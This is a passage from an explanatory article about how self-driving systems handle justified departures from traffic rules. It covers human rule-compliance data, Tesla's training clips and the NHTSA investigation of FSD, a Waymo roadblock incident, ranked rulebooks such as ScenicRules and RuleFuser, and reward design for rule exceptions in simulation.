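For following distance, they used the three-second rule, which is recommended practice in the United States. The score was the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the distance the car would cover in three seconds, again capped at 1. A car traveling at 20 meters per second should therefore leave 60 meters, so a gap of 45 meters scores 0.75.

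| Rule | Average score | How often drivers kept it strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Three-second gap | 0.867 | Over 50% of drivers |
| Speed limit | 0.967 | Over 60% of the time |

Serious violations were rare. Almost all the speed scores were above 0.75, the score for driving a third faster than the limit. The speed figures leave out vehicles traveling at less than 80% of the limit, to exclude traffic jams, so they understate how often drivers overall obey the limit. Some of the worst distance scores came from detection errors in which two vehicles appeared to overlap.

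Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people bend rules slightly to keep traffic flowing or to deal with special situations. But they measured only how much drivers deviated across the whole dataset, not what led to each deviation, so we can't use their scores to tell which departures were justified and which came from impatience. They also found that some departures are very common. A filter that removes rare actions would leave most speeding in the data, and a model that imitated the drivers at the recorded frequencies could exceed the limit up to 40% of the time in flowing traffic.

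### Tesla's graded clips

Tesla's driver-assistance software used to apply handwritten rules to whatever its cameras detected. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) says the company replaced much of this code with a neural network that learned from millions of video clips of human driving, recorded by customers' cars. Dhaval Shroff, one of the engineers, told Isaacson that the team used only clips of people handling a situation well. Musk told the human graders who assessed the clips to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do. In an early demonstration on roads littered with bins, cones and debris, the car steered around the obstacles, crossing lane lines and breaking other rules where necessary.

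This kind of grading resembles Wu and colleagues' confidence scores, but a video clip usually shows the obstacle as well as the maneuver. The grader can therefore approve a justified departure from the rules, and the network can learn what prompted it. The grading standard is weak, however, because passengers reward a smooth, quick ride, and many would give five stars to a driver who saves time with a harmless-looking shortcut.

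According to Isaacson, the great majority of drivers creep past stop signs without stopping completely, and the US regulator was considering whether to let self-driving cars do the same. If the regulator insists on a full stop, a company that trains on human driving has to search for the few clips that contain one, whereas filtering ordinarily means removing a few bad clips and keeping the rest.

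However, a car can roll through a stop sign without having learned it from anyone. Tesla's engineers deliberately programmed a feature that let cars pass some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour when they detected nobody nearby. In early 2022, before the new network existed, Tesla recalled about 54,000 vehicles to disable it.

### What the US investigation has counted

On October 7, 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD requires an attentive driver at all times. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths. It divides the reports by behavior:

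| Alleged behavior | Complaints | Reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints alleged more than one of these behaviors, so the rows overlap. By December 3, the totals had risen to 62 complaints, 14 reports under the crash-reporting order and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In that letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its own records of violations and for the number of miles driven with FSD engaged. Without the mileage, nobody can turn the counts into a rate to compare with human drivers' rate.

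In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that keyword searches of its records returned many irrelevant items, and that it still had to check 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla five more weeks. On March 20, when the case was still a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's accounts of individual crashes to April 17.

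None of these documents attributes a violation to imitation of human drivers. The investigation covers both "FSD (Supervised)" and the older "FSD (Beta)", so it includes versions that relied heavily on handwritten rules. A car can run a red light because it misreads the signal, its map is wrong or its planner chooses badly. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla to state, for each crash, what the system had perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map and what the system had planned to do. If the software mistook a red light for green, imitation of human habits isn't needed to explain the crash. If it identified the red light correctly and still planned to proceed, the training data would be one of several possible causes.

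Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. This cluster suggests a cause particular to the intersection, such as the position of its signals, more than a general tendency to run red lights.

Speeding alone also doesn't show that a self-driving car is imitating human drivers. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's Robotaxis of exceeding the limit in active school zones. NHTSA estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026), and the petitioner linked to three videos. Human drivers often speed, so imitation could explain the alleged behavior, but a car that failed to recognize the school-zone sign would behave the same way.

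### Waymo at a double yellow line and a roadblock

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver who can step in when a rule doesn't fit. In 2025 the company told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was making its cars more "confidently assertive", which it considered necessary in busy San Francisco traffic. It has given the example of crossing a double yellow line, which is normally illegal but may be necessary when something blocks the car's lane. This closely resembles the case of the van and the solid line, but the fact that Waymo wants such behavior doesn't show that its cars learned it by copying people.

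Police instructions require a different kind of exception. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

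The reports do not establish why the car tried to pass the patrol cars. Still, the incident shows that a good departure from the rules may differ little from a dangerous one. A car should go around a stopped delivery van but stay behind a patrol car that is holding traffic back, even though both are slow or stopped vehicles blocking the way. The normal rules of the road may even permit passing the patrol car, since drivers can usually overtake a slow vehicle on a freeway. A learner therefore needs to recognize who is blocking the lane and why, and ordinary driving logs probably contain few roadblocks to learn this from.

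### Ranking the rules

A rulebook ranks rules by importance, so that a car that cannot obey them all breaks the less important ones. Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for automated driving in 2019. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark with 19 rules, including ones on collisions, lane keeping, speed, progress and comfort.

One way to score a drive under a rulebook is to give each rule $r$ a weight of $2^{m_r}$, where $m_r$ is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the rules that the car breaks:

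$$E = \sum_{r\ \text{broken}} 2^{m_r}$$

With four rules in strict order, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 ensure that each rule outweighs all the lower ones combined. Breaking the second rule, for example, adds 4 to the score, while breaking both rules below it adds only 3. A long enough delay can justify crossing the line under a soft constraint, but even a wait of several hours can't if the rule against crossing ranks strictly above making progress.

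There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to rank nineteen rules, so Chang and colleagues sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. In their baseline, rules that directly affect safety come first and rules about road layout second, with progress and passenger comfort at the bottom. A car that strictly followed this baseline would never cross a solid line just to get past a stopped van. The ranking has to change with the situation. In the paper's example, progress may outrank the rules about road layout for an ambulance on duty.

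The paper opens with two real incidents. In one, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly entered oncoming traffic. In the other, a Tesla moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret the first as putting collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the second as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Under the baseline, the first maneuver would be acceptable and the second would not. But the second interpretation is uncertain, because a puddle can hide a pothole or make a car skid, so the Tesla's maneuver, like those of the drivers at the van, fits more than one set of priorities.

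Ranking the rules also makes violations easier to interpret. Chang and colleagues searched simulated traffic for situations in which two driving programs would fail. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of the runs, depending on the program and the type of scenario. The many rules included one about staying near the center of the lane, so a simple count of violations would give a slight drift the same weight as a collision.

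### Do people agree with the ranking?

Chang and colleagues compared their rulebook with human judgment using a public dataset called Reasonable Crowd. It contains 92 traffic scenarios, several possible paths through each, and annotators' choices between pairs of paths. The researchers used the rulebook to choose a path from each pair and counted how often that choice matched the annotators' combined preference.

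| Method | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| ScenicRules, one ranking for every scenario | 80.9% |
| ScenicRules, one ranking with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| ScenicRules, a separate ranking for each scenario | 85.1% to 86.0% |

The differences among the first five are small compared with the variation between test runs. The single ranking still did well, considering that Chang and colleagues chose it without fitting it to these data. The median annotator agreed with the combined preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook matched that preference almost as often as a typical person did. That figure is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, since a method that always predicted the combined preference would score 100% however much individuals disagreed.

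The higher score for separate rankings fits the idea that people's priorities depend on context. In one scenario, several pedestrians came very close to the car. The single ranking favored changing lanes to give them more room, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. However, the size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because the procedure searched for the ranking that best matched the annotators in each scenario. With the safety rules fixed at the top, the other four groups in the test can be arranged in 24 ways, and searching through them raises agreement even when it partly fits chance patterns in the data. A car also couldn't use this search to choose a ranking in a scenario that nobody has annotated.

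The definition of a violation also affects the results. By default, a car broke the rule about staying on the correct side of the road if any part of it crossed over. When Chang and colleagues counted only the car's center, the rulebook's choice changed for 69 pairs and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as crossing a solid line before they can rank the rule against it.

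For justified departures, the most important limitation is that the comparison left out the progress and comfort rules, because the dataset was not suited to testing them. Chang and colleagues note that adding these rules at the bottom of the ranking would not have reduced agreement. But a driver behind a stopped van has to decide whether progress should stay at the bottom, and the 80.9% figure provides no direct evidence about that.

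### Imitation where the data are good, rules elsewhere

Rulebooks can also support a system that learns by imitation. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024) point out in *RuleFuser* that many driving planners copy recorded paths without being trained directly on traffic rules. Such training would need examples of drivers both obeying and breaking the rules, so data from compliant drivers alone would not be enough. Human drivers may also often break strict rules. Their system therefore combines an imitation planner with one that follows a ranked list of rules, and it relies more on the rules in unfamiliar places.

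Both planners evaluate the same set of candidate paths. The rule planner gives each path a number of imaginary past examples, called pseudo-counts, with more for paths that comply better. The imitation planner estimates how much evidence the training data provide for each path, and the system adds the two:

$$\beta_{\text{post}} = \beta_{\text{prior}} + n$$

Here $\beta_{\text{prior}}$ contains the pseudo-counts from the rules, $n$ contains the evidence from human driving, and $\beta_{\text{post}}$ contains the totals, which determine the probability of each path.

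Suppose a truck blocks the lane and a strict rule planner gives 9 pseudo-counts to waiting and 1 to passing. In a familiar city, the training data might add 20 to waiting and 80 to passing, so the probability of passing is 81 out of 110, or 74%. In an unfamiliar city, where people drive the same way but the system has little relevant evidence, the data might add only 0.4 and 1.6. The probability of passing then falls to 2.6 out of 12, or 22%.

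This would keep a learned departure from the rules close to the conditions in which people demonstrated it, which is useful if the departure might be a shortcut. It would also make the car less likely to repeat a justified exception in unfamiliar places, unless the rules themselves allow it. Patrikar and colleagues' list of rules is fairly flexible. It ranks avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit above moving forward, but ranks moving forward above staying near the planned route. It has no separate rule about lane markings.

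In tests on real driving data, Boston was the familiar city and Singapore the unfamiliar one. The combined system improved on the imitation planner's safety measures by an average of 38% in unfamiliar scenes, while remaining nearly as close to human driving. These averages cover general driving, so they don't show how the system handled justified departures from traffic rules.

### Rewarding an exception in simulation

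A car can also learn an exception without demonstrations. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained simulated cars by trial and error on almost the same problem as the van. German traffic rules generally prohibit crossing a solid line but make an exception when, for example, something blocks the lane. They built 1,000 scenarios with an obstacle on an 80-meter stretch of road and used 800 for training. The cars practiced ordinary driving first, then the blocked lanes.

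The reward included penalties for breaking three rules:

$$r_{\text{rules}} = c_{\text{col}}\, r_{\text{col}} + \rho\, \ell\, (c_{\text{lane}}\, r_{\text{lane}} + r_{\text{road}})$$

The terms $r_{\text{col}}$, $r_{\text{lane}}$ and $r_{\text{road}}$ are $-1$ when the car collides, leaves its lane or leaves the road, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The distance traveled in the latest step is $\ell$, and the constants $c_{\text{col}}$ and $c_{\text{lane}}$ scale the penalties for collisions and leaving the lane. The exception for obstacles depends on $\rho$, which is normally 1 but drops to 0.1 when the car approaches one. The penalty for leaving the lane is then a tenth of its usual size, while the collision penalty stays the same.

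If $c_{\text{lane}}$ were 1, driving 20 meters outside the lane would normally lose 20 points, but only 2 near an obstacle. Reaching the end of the route in the correct lane earned 60 points, so passing an obstacle could be worthwhile even at the full penalty. This may help explain why reducing the penalty was not essential. The greatest improvement came from letting the learning program choose a whole path instead of individual steering and acceleration commands. Reducing the penalties improved the results further when the program chose paths, but had no clear effect otherwise.

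The best version usually passed the obstacle, and it failed mostly by returning to its own lane too early. A driver has to know when the reason for leaving the lane ends as well as when it begins, and a model would not learn this from a log that records only the moment of crossing.

The simulation also made the hardest part easier, because the program that adjusted the penalties received exact information from the simulator about when an obstacle was ahead. A real car would have to detect the obstacle and distinguish a parked van from a queue at a red light. The program reduced the penalty for leaving the road as well as for leaving the lane, although passing an obstacle in the oncoming lane requires only leaving the lane. Every test scenario contained an obstacle, so the results do not show how often the trained car would cross a solid line when nothing was in its way.
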